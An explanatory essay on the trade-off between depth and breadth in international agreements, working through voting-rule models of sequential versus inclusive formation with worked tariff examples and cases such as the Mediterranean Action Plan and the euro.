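# Starting small or starting wide: breadth, depth and the gradual expansion of international agreements

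## What depth and breadth mean in an international agreement

An international agreement binds only the states that join it. Governments that want a strict rule on tariffs, pollution, weapons or, more recently, the most capable AI systems must therefore decide how much the agreement will require (its depth) and which states will belong to it (its breadth). The two conflict because each additional member has its own limit on what it will accept. Committed states, meaning those that want deeper cooperation than the rest, have three broad options. They can make a strict agreement among themselves. They can invite nearly everyone at the start and accept the weaker terms that reluctant states are willing to sign. Or they can make the strict agreement first and admit other states over time.

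Many international organisations have grown in this last way, starting with far fewer members than they have now. In 1998 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that states may have a strategic reason to start small. Their argument is about how deep a large agreement ends up being, but readers can easily mistake it for a simpler point about small clubs, so its terms need careful definition.

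### Depth, and why high compliance says little about it

The definition of depth comes from an earlier paper by the same three scholars, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). They defined depth as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They would have preferred to measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures, but settled for this more workable measure because nobody can say with confidence what a perfect treaty would deliver.

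Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty either. The paper offers two rough stand-ins: the situation when governments signed, or a projection of the trend up to that point. The choice between them can greatly change how deep a treaty appears. Suppose emissions were already falling by 3 percent a year when governments signed a treaty requiring a 15 percent cut over five years. The treaty looks substantial compared with emissions at signing, but it adds almost nothing to the trend, which would have cut emissions by about 14 percent anyway. The paper also acknowledges that where states have little to gain from cooperating, even a treaty that captures all of the gain will look shallow by this measure.

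Downs and his co-authors needed the concept for a dispute about compliance. A group of scholars they called the managerial school, including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, with little enforcement. These scholars argued that violations usually result from ambiguous wording, weak administration, or economic and social change beyond a government's control, and rarely from deliberate cheating. This seemed to imply that future treaties could rely on advice, aid and openness, largely without punishment.

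Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the inference drawn from it. States choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. The paper compares them to school orchestras, which pick easier music when they have little time to rehearse. In its example, a school-board member counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district, where rehearsal time was cut, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds equally few in both and wrongly concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, because she ignores the difficulty of the music. A count of treaty violations has the same flaw unless it allows for how difficult the treaties were.

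A small model in the paper illustrates this with two states that each charge a 100 percent tariff if they have no treaty. Under a treaty that cuts both tariffs equally, each state could gain in the short run by cheating, and deeper cuts increase this temptation faster than they increase the treaty's benefits. The only deterrent is that the other state will stop cooperating for a while. If future gains are discounted at 5 percent a period, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even the threat of a permanent breakdown can sustain a cut of no more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs assumed in the model, but wherever states are tempted to cheat, a deeper agreement needs a heavier penalty. Near-perfect compliance with a shallow treaty is therefore poor evidence of how well a deep one would work.

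The same paper then examined past treaties and found less depth than their reputations suggested. The interim agreement from the first strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at their existing number. The Americans were building no new ones at the time, and the Soviets could finish those under construction. The follow-up treaty, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in chlorofluorocarbon emissions that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was supposed to bring about came before states ratified it.

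The depth of later arms treaties is harder to judge. START, the strategic arms reduction treaty, cut warheads by about 40 percent, a deep cut compared with anything the two sides had planned before. But the Soviet political system behind those plans had collapsed, so they no longer showed what Moscow would have done without a treaty. Any claim that an agreement is deep depends on a guess about what states would have done without it.

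### The Mediterranean Plan

Downs and colleagues cited the Mediterranean Action Plan as an agreement that included nearly everyone and required very little. Mediterranean governments adopted it in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and gave it legal form a year later in the Barcelona Convention. The convention's parties are now 21 Mediterranean countries and the European Union. According to the 1996 paper, the governments reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping and provided no means of enforcing the minimal targets that remained. The paper called the result "an embarrassing failure".

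The convention's protocols, which contain its detailed rules, support much of this. Gabriela Kütting reviewed them in the *International Journal of Peace Studies*. The 1976 protocol on dumping prohibited ships and aircraft from dumping listed substances and required permits for others, so "every meaningful restriction" is too strong. But it didn't cover routine discharges, such as the oil that tankers release when they load and unload, even though oil was the main worry of the Plan's designers. The 1980 protocol on pollution from land listed substances that governments should control but set no emission limits, deadlines or phase-outs. Governments were to adopt guidelines progressively. Kütting argues that because the region was so divided, officials came to see cooperation itself as the achievement. In 1995 the parties agreed on a much stricter text that bans all dumping except for a short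 list of materials, such as dredged sediment and fish waste, but UNEP still lists that text as not in force.

The evidence on the Plan's results is weaker than the evidence on its terms. The 1996 paper cites rising pollution, dolphin hunting and the widespread use of illegal drift nets as signs of failure, but the drift net ban was a European Union rule and not part of the Plan. Rising pollution does not show that the Plan had no effect, since pollution might have risen faster without it. Scholars have disagreed sharply about the Plan's record. Frantzi (2008), in *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?*, judged that the Plan was a success when governments created it but that its performance as an institution had since become inadequate. The case shows that an agreement can include almost every country in a region and set few binding limits, but one treaty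 cannot show that broad membership caused the shortage of limits, or that a smaller group would have agreed on more.

### What the words leave out

The 1996 definition refers to what a treaty requires, and the same work notes that what a treaty achieves may be quite different. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, calls the first de jure depth and the second de facto depth. Researchers assess de jure depth by reading the agreement's text, and de facto depth by estimating how much membership changed what governments or traders did.

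The gap between what an agreement requires and what its parties do can be wide. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, was among the most ambitious arms agreements ever made, and all its major parties broke it. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came to nearly 36,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. In a milder and more recent case, the parties to the Mediterranean agreement adopted six new or updated regional plans in 2021 and 2023, with binding measures on matters such as sewage and litter. These plans deepen the agreement on paper, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–5 December 2025* (2025) records that at the parties' meeting in Cairo that month, the chair of the compliance committee was still noting how few governments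 submit the required reports on what they have done.

Depth on paper also has several parts. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, quote the Mediterranean passage to illustrate the supposed dilemma, but object that a single scale from shallow to deep is too simple. A treaty may have precise obligations and weak monitoring, or vague obligations and a strong secretariat. They contrast the United Nations climate convention, whose main duties concern reporting and review, with its Kyoto Protocol, which set numerical emission targets for a specific group of countries to meet by a specific year. Trade specialists also use "deep" for agreements that cover domestic rules such as labour or environmental standards. Such agreements can still require very little that their members were not already doing.

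Breadth is the share of the states concerned that belong to an agreement. For example, 22 parties amount to almost everyone around the Mediterranean but would be a small minority in a treaty on the world's climate. Writers on the European Union usually call breadth "width."

Breadth, the number of members in an agreement, is separate from scope, the range of subjects it covers. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats membership and scope as distinct design choices. The 1965 deal on car trade between the United States and Canada had two members and one subject. The world trade system has added both new countries and new sectors, such as agriculture and services. Governments sometimes widen the scope to win members, as when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.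 A wider scope is therefore no sign of greater depth, and may have been needed to attract more members.

### Five states and one tariff

Theorists study how membership affects depth by placing states on a line. They assume that an agreement sets a single number that every member must observe, such as a maximum tariff. This number is the treaty level, and a lower level means a deeper commitment. Each state's place on the line is its ideal point, the level it would choose if it alone could decide for everyone. The further a proposal is from that point, the less the state likes it.

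In a simple example, five states, A to E, have ideal points at tariffs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Without an agreement, all five would charge 60 percent. A and B are the committed states, D and E are the reluctant ones, and C, with two states on either side, is the median state. If three of the five votes are enough to change the treaty, the tariff settles at C's ideal point of 30 percent, because C, D and E would vote against anything lower and A, B and C would vote against anything higher.

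Many institutions require more than a bare majority for important decisions, which lets a minority block them. Under a two-thirds rule, four of the five states must agree. A tariff of 40 then cannot be lowered, because D and E refuse, and a tariff of 20 cannot be raised, because A and B refuse. Levels between 20 and 40 cannot be changed either. The levels that no sufficient majority would vote to replace form the stable range, which game theorists call the core.

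| Votes needed out of five | Stable range of tariffs |
|---|---|
| 3 (simple majority) | 30 percent only |
| 4 (two-thirds) | 20 to 40 percent |
| 5 (unanimity) | 10 to 50 percent |

A stricter voting rule therefore protects whatever level the members have already reached, but does not by itself make an agreement shallow or deep. If the five begin at 60 and lower the tariff in small steps, a two-thirds rule stops them at 40. A single large proposal could take them much further, because D, whose ideal is 40, prefers 21 to 60 and would supply the fourth vote. The final tariff depends on the starting tariff and on who makes the proposals.

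The example assumes that every member must accept the same tariff. Gilligan (2004) showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the conflict between breadth and depth follows from requiring all members to adopt the same policy. For a broad class of problems, the conflict disappears when members may set different policies.

### The claim of 1998

Suppose A, B and C make an agreement without the other two. Under the same two-thirds rule, two votes out of three are enough, and the tariff settles at 20, B's ideal point. That is deeper than the 30 that a simple majority of all five would choose, because leaving out the reluctant states lowers the median. The 1996 paper had raised the possibility of restricting membership to states that would seldom need to break the rules, so that the gain in depth might outweigh the loss of the others. It left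 open ("We do not know") whether states had to choose between depth and a wide community.

The 1998 paper compares agreements that all end up large. Some start by inclusive formation, in which the designers invite nearly all the states they eventually hope to have. Others use sequential construction, in which a small group of committed states founds the agreement and admits the rest later, in order of their commitment. The paper claims that large agreements that began small will be deeper than those that began large. It does not claim that an agreement keeps all of its early depth as it grows, and it does not recommend staying small.

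The example compares two agreements with the same five members. All five states negotiated the first together from the start. A, B and C founded the second, then admitted D and later E. Under a two-thirds rule, the tariff could settle at 40 in the first agreement and 20 in the second, and in neither case could the members find the four votes needed to change it.

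## Why admitting every state at once can hold an agreement back

Both outcomes in the five-state example follow from a general result about voting, Proposition 1 in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. The result holds for any number of members and any required majority, and it explains how a large agreement can stay unchanged long after most of its members want something stricter.

The states are numbered from 1, the most committed, to n, the most reluctant, and share a common treaty level T. A state's loss is the square of the distance between T and its ideal point, so a level ten points too high is as bad for it as one ten points too low, and four times as bad as one five points off. Changing T requires the votes of at least a share z of the members.

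A change needs U votes, where U is the smallest whole number that is at least zn. Let L = n − U + 1. According to the proposition, the stable range runs from state L's ideal point to state U's.

Counting votes is enough to prove it. If T is above state U's ideal point, states 1 to U all prefer that ideal point to T, and they have enough votes to lower the level. Once T is at or below state U's ideal point, states U to n will oppose any further cut, which leaves at most U − 1 votes in favour, one too few. The same count from the other end gives the lower limit. States L to n, of which there are U, can raise any level that is below state L's ideal point, but at or above that point at most U − 1 states will vote to raise it.

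The case in the 1998 paper has 31 states and a two-thirds rule. Two-thirds of 31 is 20.67, so a change needs 21 votes, and L, the smallest number of states that can block a change, is 31 − 21 + 1 = 11. Any level between the ideal points of states 11 and 21 stays in place, because the 11 states at either end of the line can block a move away from them.

The International Whaling Commission's 2026 meeting is a rough example of such a deadlock. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda, meant to help bring back commercial whaling, was withdrawn on the last day. Supporters of a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, an idea that dates from the 1990s, again fell short of the majority they needed, according to *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) in the German newspaper taz. The example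 is only rough because whaling policy is not a single number, but neither camp could replace the existing rules.

### Where the first agreement lands

The proposition gives a range of possible levels rather than a single level. If a randomly chosen state makes the proposal, the expected level is close to the ideal point of the median state, state 16.

Suppose, for example, that the 31 ideal points are tariffs of 20, 21, 22 and so on up to 50 percent, and that every state would charge 60 percent without an agreement. State 11 wants 30 percent, state 16 wants 35 and state 21 wants 40. Any of states 11 to 21 can propose its own ideal point and expect it to last. States 1 to 10 want a tariff below 30 and might get one passed at first, because the alternative is 60. But 21 states would later vote to raise it, so the best lasting proposal these ten can make is 30. For the same reason, states 22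 to 31 can do no better than 40. The average lasting proposal across all 31 possible proposers is 35.

The proposers' choices vary widely around that average. Eleven of the 31 would choose 30 and another eleven would choose 40, so the treaty has about a 70 percent chance of starting at one end of the range or the other.

A fuller model of the bargaining supports the average outcome but suggests a narrower spread. In Cardona and Ponsatí's *Bargaining one-dimensional policies and the efficiency of super majority rules* (2008), randomly chosen members also make proposals, but voters can reject an offer and wait for a better one. If the members' ideal points are symmetric around the centre, the average outcome stays there under every majority rule. As members become more patient, the range of proposals that can pass narrows towards a single level. If the ideal points are not symmetric, that level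 depends on the majority required, so the result for state 16 relies on symmetry.

Cardona and Ponsatí also found that a stricter majority narrows the spread of outcomes, so in a symmetric group whose members dislike risk, everyone would prefer unanimity. But in their model, members decide once and for all. A treaty usually has to last while governments change their minds, and under those conditions a stricter majority has the opposite effect.

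### When every state wants more cooperation

Suppose the tariff starts at 35 percent and every state's preferred tariff falls by one percentage point a year. After one year, 16 of the 31 states want a lower tariff. After five years, 20 do, but the tariff is still 35 percent because a cut needs 21 votes.

By then the stable range has moved from 30–40 percent down to 25–35. The treaty has not changed, so it is now at the top of the range, the end the reluctant states prefer, instead of in the middle. In the sixth year state 21 wants 34 percent and casts the missing vote for a lower tariff. From then on the tariff falls only as fast as state 21's preferred tariff does. After ten years it is 30 percent, while the median state wants 25.

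The starting level makes no difference to this result. A treaty that began at 40 percent would fall by a point every year, and one that began at 30 would not change for a decade, but both would be at 30 percent in the tenth year. A lucky first proposal makes the treaty deeper for some years, but after that state 21 determines how its depth changes.

The required majority matters much more, as the same example shows under four rules.

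| Votes needed out of 31 | Stable range at the start | Years before a tariff of 35 percent begins to fall | Tariff after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (simple majority) | 35 percent only | 0 | 25 percent |
| 21 (two-thirds) | 30 to 40 percent | 5 | 30 percent |
| 24 (three-quarters) | 27 to 43 percent | 8 | 33 percent |
| 31 (unanimity) | 20 to 50 percent | 15 | 35 percent |

Under simple majority rule, U and L are both 16, so the stable range is a single point. As soon as state 16 wants a lower tariff, states 1 to 16 have the votes to adopt it, so the treaty tariff falls as fast as the median state wants. The most committed members still face a higher tariff than they want. State 1, for example, wants 10 percent by the tenth year and gets 25. But states 17 to 21 no longer cause extra delay.

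The two-thirds rule looks worse in this example than it might be, for two reasons. First, all the states move at the same speed, so state 21 always stays five points behind state 16. If preferences converged, with reluctant states moving faster than the others, that gap would narrow, and so would the treaty's lag. Second, members revise the tariff in small, frequent steps. If they instead left it at 35 until the tenth year, state 21 would then want 30 and would prefer any tariff between 25 and 35 to the existing one. A committed state with the only chance to make a proposal could therefore win 21 votes for a tariff just above 25, which is almost exactly what the median state wants.

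Governments that think ahead may be less willing to change policy than the example implies. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, studied two players who choose repeatedly between two policies. Their preferences shift at random, and the policy they last adopted stays in force until both agree to change it. A player may refuse a policy it likes today because the other could later block a return to the old one. If the players are very patient, this caution can stop all change, even when their preferences are nearly the same.

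With more than two voters, a higher required majority causes delay because more members must agree and because each becomes more guarded about agreeing. In Dziuda and Loeper's basic model, preferences swing back and forth, as governments' preferences might with recessions or public opinion. A government that expects to want ever deeper cooperation has less reason to fear a cut it cannot reverse. So the problem should be worst where governments doubt that their present enthusiasm will last.

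One possible remedy is an automatic expiry date, after which policy returns to a fixed default. Voters then don't have to worry about how a decision now will affect their bargaining position later. For many treaties, though, the default would be no treaty, so members would risk losing what they already had.

### The cost of waiting

The committed states could avoid the lag by waiting until preferences settle before inviting everyone. In the example, suppose ideal points fall for ten years and then stop. A treaty made at that point could start at 25 percent, the median state's new ideal point, whereas the early treaty under the two-thirds rule would be stuck at 30 percent.

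Until then, however, every state charges 60 percent. Measured by squared distance, state 16 loses a total of 8,785 over ten years of waiting, compared with 155 under the early treaty. Afterwards, its loss is 25 a year lower under the late treaty than under the early one. At that rate, it would take about 345 years to make up for the wait, and if state 16 discounted the future at 5 percent a year, it never would.

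These totals depend on the assumed 60 percent and on squaring the distances, which gives very poor outcomes heavy weight. Waiting does much less harm where states would behave almost as well without a treaty. Still, losing a decade of cooperation is generally worse than accepting a modest flaw in an agreement that already achieves most of its aims. Governments also cannot know when preferences will settle, and if membership helps to change reluctant states' minds, waiting delays that change too. Sequential construction is meant to avoid both the delay and the flaw by letting committed states start at once and controlling when the others enter.

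### What the model leaves out

Simple majority rule seems to fix the lag easily, partly because states in the model must accept the result and cannot stay out, cheat or leave. Gilligan objects that this treats states like districts in a national legislature, which must obey a law even if their representatives voted against it. But a state can decline to sign a treaty, or sign it and break it.

The omission matters even in the simple tariff example. State 31 wants a tariff of 50 percent, so a treaty tariff of 35 percent is further from its ideal point than the 60 percent every state would charge without a treaty. The same is true of states 29 and 30, so all three would be better off with no agreement, yet in the model they are members from the first day.

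In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) examined which voting rules can last when nobody can force a government to comply. In their main model, a joint step works only if every member takes part. In their two-member example, one member gains 0.5 from a step and the other loses 0.2. Because they gain 0.3 together, both would do better over many such decisions under a rule that let either one commit them both. But the member that loses this time will go along only if it cares enough about the future gains it would forfeit by defecting.

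If governments care too little about the future, unanimity is the best rule that can last. Rules that allow members to be outvoted, such as a two-thirds rule, survive more easily where governments are stable, make decisions often and mostly want the same things. Payments to the losing side help, but are not always enough.

Majority rule probably has worse prospects in the 31-state case than in Maggi and Morelli's model. Members in that model do not know which side of a future vote they will be on, so each can expect to win some of the time. State 31 knows that it will be among the last to want any cut in the tariff, so it has little to gain from a rule that lets others outvote it. Unanimity would protect it and might persuade it to join, but the tariff would then stay at 35 percent for fifteen years. The committed states may have to choose between a voting rule that lets the treaty deepen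 and one that reluctant states will accept.

The model also requires every member to accept the same treaty level. Gilligan points out that if each state would follow its own ideal point without a treaty, a common tariff ceiling of 35 percent would not require states 1 to 15 to change their tariffs. They could even raise them to 35 percent and still comply. A treaty with differentiated commitments could hold those states to lower tariffs without requiring the same of state 21.

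## How admitting states in order of commitment preserves depth

Under sequential construction, each admission brings more states under the agreement, which existing members value, but it also gives those states votes they can use to relax the terms. Members favour enlargement when the wider coverage is worth more to them than the depth they could lose.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* turns this into a rule for agreements whose members decide by simple majority. Under its Proposition 2, a group of outsiders enters at once, never, or when the member with the deciding vote is exactly as well off with them as without them. Which of these happens depends largely on how far and how fast the outsiders' preferences move.

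### Three founders and six applicants

In the 1998 model, convergence of preferences is quick at first and then levels off. A simple formula with that shape is

u(t) = u∞ + (u0 − u∞)e^(−λt)

Here u(t) is a state's ideal point after t years, u0 is its ideal point at the start, u∞ is the value it approaches, and λ sets the speed. When λ is 0.2 a year, the state closes about 18 percent of the remaining gap each year.

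In a simple constructed example, three states found an agreement on tariffs. Their ideal points are 10, 12 and 14 percent and do not change, so under simple majority rule the tariff is 12 percent. Six less committed states then apply at the same time. If all six are admitted, the median member is the fifth of nine, the second most committed applicant. Its ideal point falls from 48 percent towards 16 percent at λ = 0.2.

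The newcomers' entry would bring each founder a benefit of 64 a year. A founder's loss from a tariff is the squared distance between that tariff and its ideal one, so the benefit would offset the loss from a tariff eight points from its ideal.

The founder at 12 already has its preferred tariff. After entry the tariff will be whatever the fifth state wants, so this founder will accept anything up to 20, where a loss of 64 cancels the benefit. The fifth state's ideal point reaches 20 when 32e^(−0.2t) equals 4, which takes 5 × ln 8 years, or about 10.4. The existing tariff is two points from what each of the other two founders wants, so each already loses 4 a year. Each can therefore bear a loss of 68 after entry, or a distance of about 8.2 points.

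| Founder's ideal point | Highest tariff it would accept in return for entry | Years until it favours entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 18.2 percent | 13.3 |
| 12 percent | 20.0 percent | 10.4 |
| 14 percent | 22.2 percent | 8.2 |

The applicants need two votes out of three, so they enter after 10.4 years, when the founder at 12 joins the founder at 14 in favour. The founder at 12 has no reason to hold out longer, because the fifth state's ideal point keeps falling and every year from then on is better for that founder with the newcomers than without them.

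The other two outcomes in Proposition 2 occur at other values of the benefit from entry. If entry were worth 1,296 a year or more, the founder at 12 would admit the applicants on the first day, because a tariff of 48 would lose it 1,296 a year. If entry were worth 16 or less, it would never admit them, because the fifth state's ideal point never quite comes within four points of its own. The outcome also depends on where convergence stops. With a benefit of 64, the applicants never win a majority if the fifth state's ideal point stops falling while still above 20, and no founder would agree if it stopped above 22.2.

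In the meantime, the founders benefit greatly from excluding the other states. If all nine states had formed the agreement together under simple majority rule, the tariff would have started at 48 and taken 10.4 years to reach 20. Over that period, the founder at 12 would have had losses of about 3,806 and benefits of 665.

Once the six join, the founders' head start no longer affects the tariff. The tariff jumps from 12 to 20 on the day of entry and then drifts down towards 16, as it would have if all nine had been members from the start. Simple majority rule gives the median member what it wants, whatever the agreement's history. Proposition 2 therefore explains how founders can avoid the shallow years, but a different voting rule is needed to explain why a large agreement that began small should stay deeper than one that began large.

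### Admitting a few at a time

Economists who study the European Union have found the same trade-off. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), in *International Unions*, modelled countries that set a common level of public spending by majority vote. Every new member makes the common spending more valuable to the others but may shift the median member's preference. A majority accepts a single applicant only if that shift is small enough. Two applicants on opposite sides of the median get in easily, since together they leave it unchanged. Sequential construction never has this advantage, because all its applicants are on the reluctant side.

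A stricter admission rule makes enlargement even harder. Under unanimity, the member furthest from the applicants decides. In the tariff example, that member is the founder at 10, and the six would wait 13.3 years instead of 10.4.

Founders could try to shorten the wait by admitting a few states at a time. *The Political Economy of International Unions* (2001), an earlier version of the same work, explains why this can help. An applicant's exact preferences don't affect its chances of admission unless they are right next to the median. Members care about the gap between the current median and the next member on the applicant's side, because that member will become the new median.

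Suppose each of the six outsiders brings every founder a sixth of the total benefit, or about 10.7 a year. If the founders admit only the two most committed applicants, the median of the five members is the founder who wants a tariff of 14. The tariff therefore rises only to 14, even if both newcomers want 48. The founder who wants 12 loses 4 a year from the higher tariff and gains 21.3 from the new members. The other two founders also gain overall, so all three would admit the pair on the first day.

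From then on, the founders need to care which states they admit. The next two entrants would bring the membership to seven, and the median member would then be the most committed of the four newcomers. If the founders admit states in order of commitment, the tariff rises as little as possible at each membership size.

But admission in stages also changes who decides on the next stage. Suppose preferences have stopped moving and the fifth state's ideal point has settled at 20.3. The founders would refuse to admit all six outsiders together, because a tariff of 20.3 gives the founder at 12 a loss of about 69 a year, slightly more than the benefit of 64. They would still gain from admitting only the first two.

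Those two would have votes, however, and the deciding vote would pass to the founder at 14. Admitting the remaining four applicants would bring that founder benefits of 42.7 a year and cost it 39.7, so it would let them in. The founder at 12 would then be in the nine-member agreement it had wanted to avoid. If it looks ahead and gives enough weight to later years, it will turn down the first two applicants, although it would be happy to admit only them. The founder at 10 has even more reason to refuse, and the two founders together form a majority.

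Proposition 2 leaves out this kind of foresight, which is central to the model in Roberts's (2015) *Dynamic voting in clubs*. Members vote on the size of their club knowing that any newcomers will vote on the next change. The club keeps growing or keeps shrinking until it stops. It may stop at a size that its median member considers wrong, because a step towards the right size would give control to members who would go further. Growth can stop in this way even if the median member at every size would like the club to be bigger. The pause may not last long, since an unexpected change in circumstances can start the club growing again.

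In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) reached a similar conclusion about political institutions more generally, which is that people often resist changes that would make the whole group better off because they expect them to lead to further changes.

The number of founders can therefore determine how large the agreement eventually becomes. With the fifth state at 20.3, three founders who look ahead would admit nobody, while a founding group of the five most committed states would go on to admit the other four. Alesina and Grilli (1993), in *On the Feasibility of a One‐Speed or Multispeed European Monetary Union*, found that the final membership of a common European currency would depend on how many countries began it, and they doubted that a small group could go first and bring in the rest later. The euro did grow in stages,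 from 11 countries in 1999 to 21 in 2026, but it started with 11 of the Union's 15 members at the time, so it is weak evidence on whether a small group can expand this way.

Payments between states might remove some of these obstacles. In Heitzig's model (*Does the grand coalition form?*, 2026), states can pay one another without limit, and an agreement that reaches full membership lasts. To prove that states always reach full membership, Heitzig still needed further conditions, such as there being only three states or the states caring little about the future.

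### Entry without votes

The founders' difficulty comes from the newcomers' votes, so one answer is to admit states without voting rights. Alesina and colleagues note that a union could then accept any country. Their example, Russia and NATO, is poor because Russia never became a member. But the logic is sound from the founders' side, since in the tariff example they would keep their tariff of 12 and collect the benefit of 64 from the first day.

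The applicants may not want to join at once. Suppose that the fifth state would also gain 64 a year from membership, and that while it stays outside it charges the tariff it likes best. On the first day that tariff is 48 percent. The state would lose 1,296 a year by accepting 12 percent, so it stays out. It becomes willing to join after 10.4 years, when its preferred tariff has fallen to 20 percent. The founders would have admitted it with a vote on the same date. The agreement therefore gains the fifth state no sooner than it would have with a vote, but it keeps a tariff of 12 percent instead of accepting one of 20. The more reluctant applicants join later still, or not at all.

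Few governments would join an organisation that makes rules for them but permanently denies them a vote. A more realistic way to protect depth is to give newcomers full votes but require more than a simple majority to change the agreement's terms.

### How a two-thirds rule protects depth

Proposition 3 covers an agreement that keeps adding members after states' preferences have stopped changing. In this case, a two-thirds rule helps the committed states, although it delayed progress in an inclusive agreement.

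Suppose there are fifteen states, numbered from 1, the most committed, to 15, the most reluctant. States 1 to 5 create an agreement at the depth state 3 prefers, then admit the others one by one in numerical order. Each new member is more reluctant than the existing ones, so its entry tends to shift the range of stable depths towards shallower levels. The treaty changes only when its depth falls outside that range.

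With eight members, a change needs six votes, but only five states, 4 to 8, want a shallower agreement. The ninth member supplies the sixth vote, and the level moves to state 4's ideal point. It stops there because state 4 will not vote to go further. Three more states must then join to move the level by one more state.

| Members | Votes needed under the two-thirds rule | Stable range under the two-thirds rule | Level under the two-thirds rule | Level under simple majority |
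|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | States 2 to 4 | State 3 | State 3 |
| 8 | 6 | States 3 to 6 | State 3 | State 4 |
| 9 | 6 | States 4 to 6 | State 4 | State 5 |
| 12 | 8 | States 5 to 8 | State 5 | State 6 |
| 15 | 10 | States 6 to 10 | State 6 | State 8 |

By the time all fifteen states have joined, the treaty is at state 6's ideal point. Under simple majority rule it would be at state 8's, because every second entrant moves the median by one place. The founders lose some depth under either rule, but they lose three places here instead of the five they would lose under simple majority.

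If all fifteen states had founded the agreement together under the two-thirds rule, its level could have settled anywhere between the ideal points of states 6 and 10. With a randomly chosen proposer and evenly spaced ideal points, the average would have been state 8's ideal point. The agreement that started small has the same members, voting rule and stable range, but it is deeper because its level began below that range and rose only to the deep end, where there were no longer enough votes to raise it further.

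This mechanism, which depends on the voting rule, is behind the claim that large agreements that began small are deeper. A three-quarters rule would leave the level at state 4's ideal point, and unanimity would keep it at state 3's. Under simple majority, the agreement that grew and the inclusive agreement end at the same level.

The table assumes that members relax the treaty in small steps, but a larger proposal could relax it further. If ideal points are evenly spaced, state 4 slightly prefers a level just deeper than state 5's ideal point to one at state 3's, so at nine members a reluctant state could propose that level and win the vote. The same could happen at later enlargements. But even if every proposal went as far as the votes allowed, the final level would be just deeper than state 7's ideal point, and so still deeper than state 8's.

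Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that all the outsiders want to join an agreement that is deeper than they would like and that they will have little power to change. The second is that no member responds to being outvoted by leaving or breaking the rules. On paper, depth is best protected where reluctant members have the most to complain about, so founders who rely too heavily on this protection may preserve the agreement's text but lose member states or their compliance.

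### Why the best voting rule changes

The two propositions support different voting rules at different times. While members' preferences are still moving towards deeper cooperation, simple majority rule serves the committed states better, because it avoids the lag that a two-thirds rule causes. Once preferences settle, existing members no longer press for a deeper treaty, and the main pressure for change comes from new members, who want a shallower one. A two-thirds rule makes that change harder to pass.

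The committed states would therefore do best with majority rule while preferences converge and a stricter rule afterwards. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* notes that such a switch would be politically hard.

The first difficulty is timing, because nobody can observe that convergence has ended. A pause of several years may be permanent, or it may be a temporary result of a recession or an election. Members who expect further progress will want to keep the rule that lets the treaty deepen, and if they are right, switching early would lock in a treaty that most members soon find too weak. If the switch comes late, reluctant newcomers may already have voted in shallower terms, which the switch would then protect.

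The reluctant members have a further reason to refuse, because under simple majority rule each new entrant who shares their views brings them closer to controlling the agreement. A two-thirds rule would remove that prospect just before they gained control. They would recognise the proposal as an attempt to preserve terms that the founders chose without them. Voting rules are usually part of the treaty itself, and many treaties can be amended only with every member's consent, so a few reluctant states could block the switch.

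The founders could adopt the stricter rule at the start, while they agree with one another and before other states join. But the rule could then delay them while their own preferences are still changing. This risk is smaller for a group that already wants roughly the same thing and expects to keep wanting it, like the three founders in the tariff example, than for a group that starts with modest terms and hopes to deepen them.

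Requiring unanimity makes it harder for members to deepen an agreement later. *Widening and Deepening* (Berglof, Burkart and colleagues, 2008) models members who must agree unanimously on a common reform, so the member with the highest costs determines how far it goes. The stronger members can respond by threatening to form an inner club. An agreement that has grown large under a unanimity rule may therefore have to deepen as it began, with a smaller group going ahead of the rest.

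### Where starting small is worth the trouble

According to the 1998 paper, sequential construction helps most when preferences are skewed and converge at a moderate speed. The tariff example shows why.

Preferences are skewed in the relevant way when a few states want much deeper cooperation than most others. An agreement that included everyone would then start close to what the reluctant majority wants and far from what the committed few could achieve alone. In the example, the founders' median is 12 percent and the median of all nine states is 48. If the fifth state's ideal point had started at 22 instead, with everything else the same, the founders would have admitted the applicants after about two years. Excluding them so briefly would have gained the founders little and might have annoyed states they needed later.

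The speed of convergence matters in a similar way, because the waiting time is inversely proportional to λ. If preferences converged ten times as fast, at λ = 2, the six outsiders would enter after just over a year. An inclusive agreement under simple majority rule would reach a tariff of 20 percent just as quickly, so the choice between the two strategies would hardly matter. At λ = 0.02, the wait would be 104 years. Sequential construction would still protect the founders' depth, but in practice the agreement would stay small. The strategy delivers both depth and breadth only between these extremes.

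The calculation also assumes that outsiders' preferences converge at the same rate whether or not they are members. If membership itself changes a state, admission in order of commitment may be the wrong order. *Club Enlargement* models a club that gains from a new member only if that member carries out a costly reform. The club can admit an applicant early and use its limited enforcement powers to make it reform, or it can insist on reform first. Wealthy applicants enter early because they can pay a higher entrance fee. Among poor applicants, the less advanced enter early and reform as members, while the more advanced must reform first.

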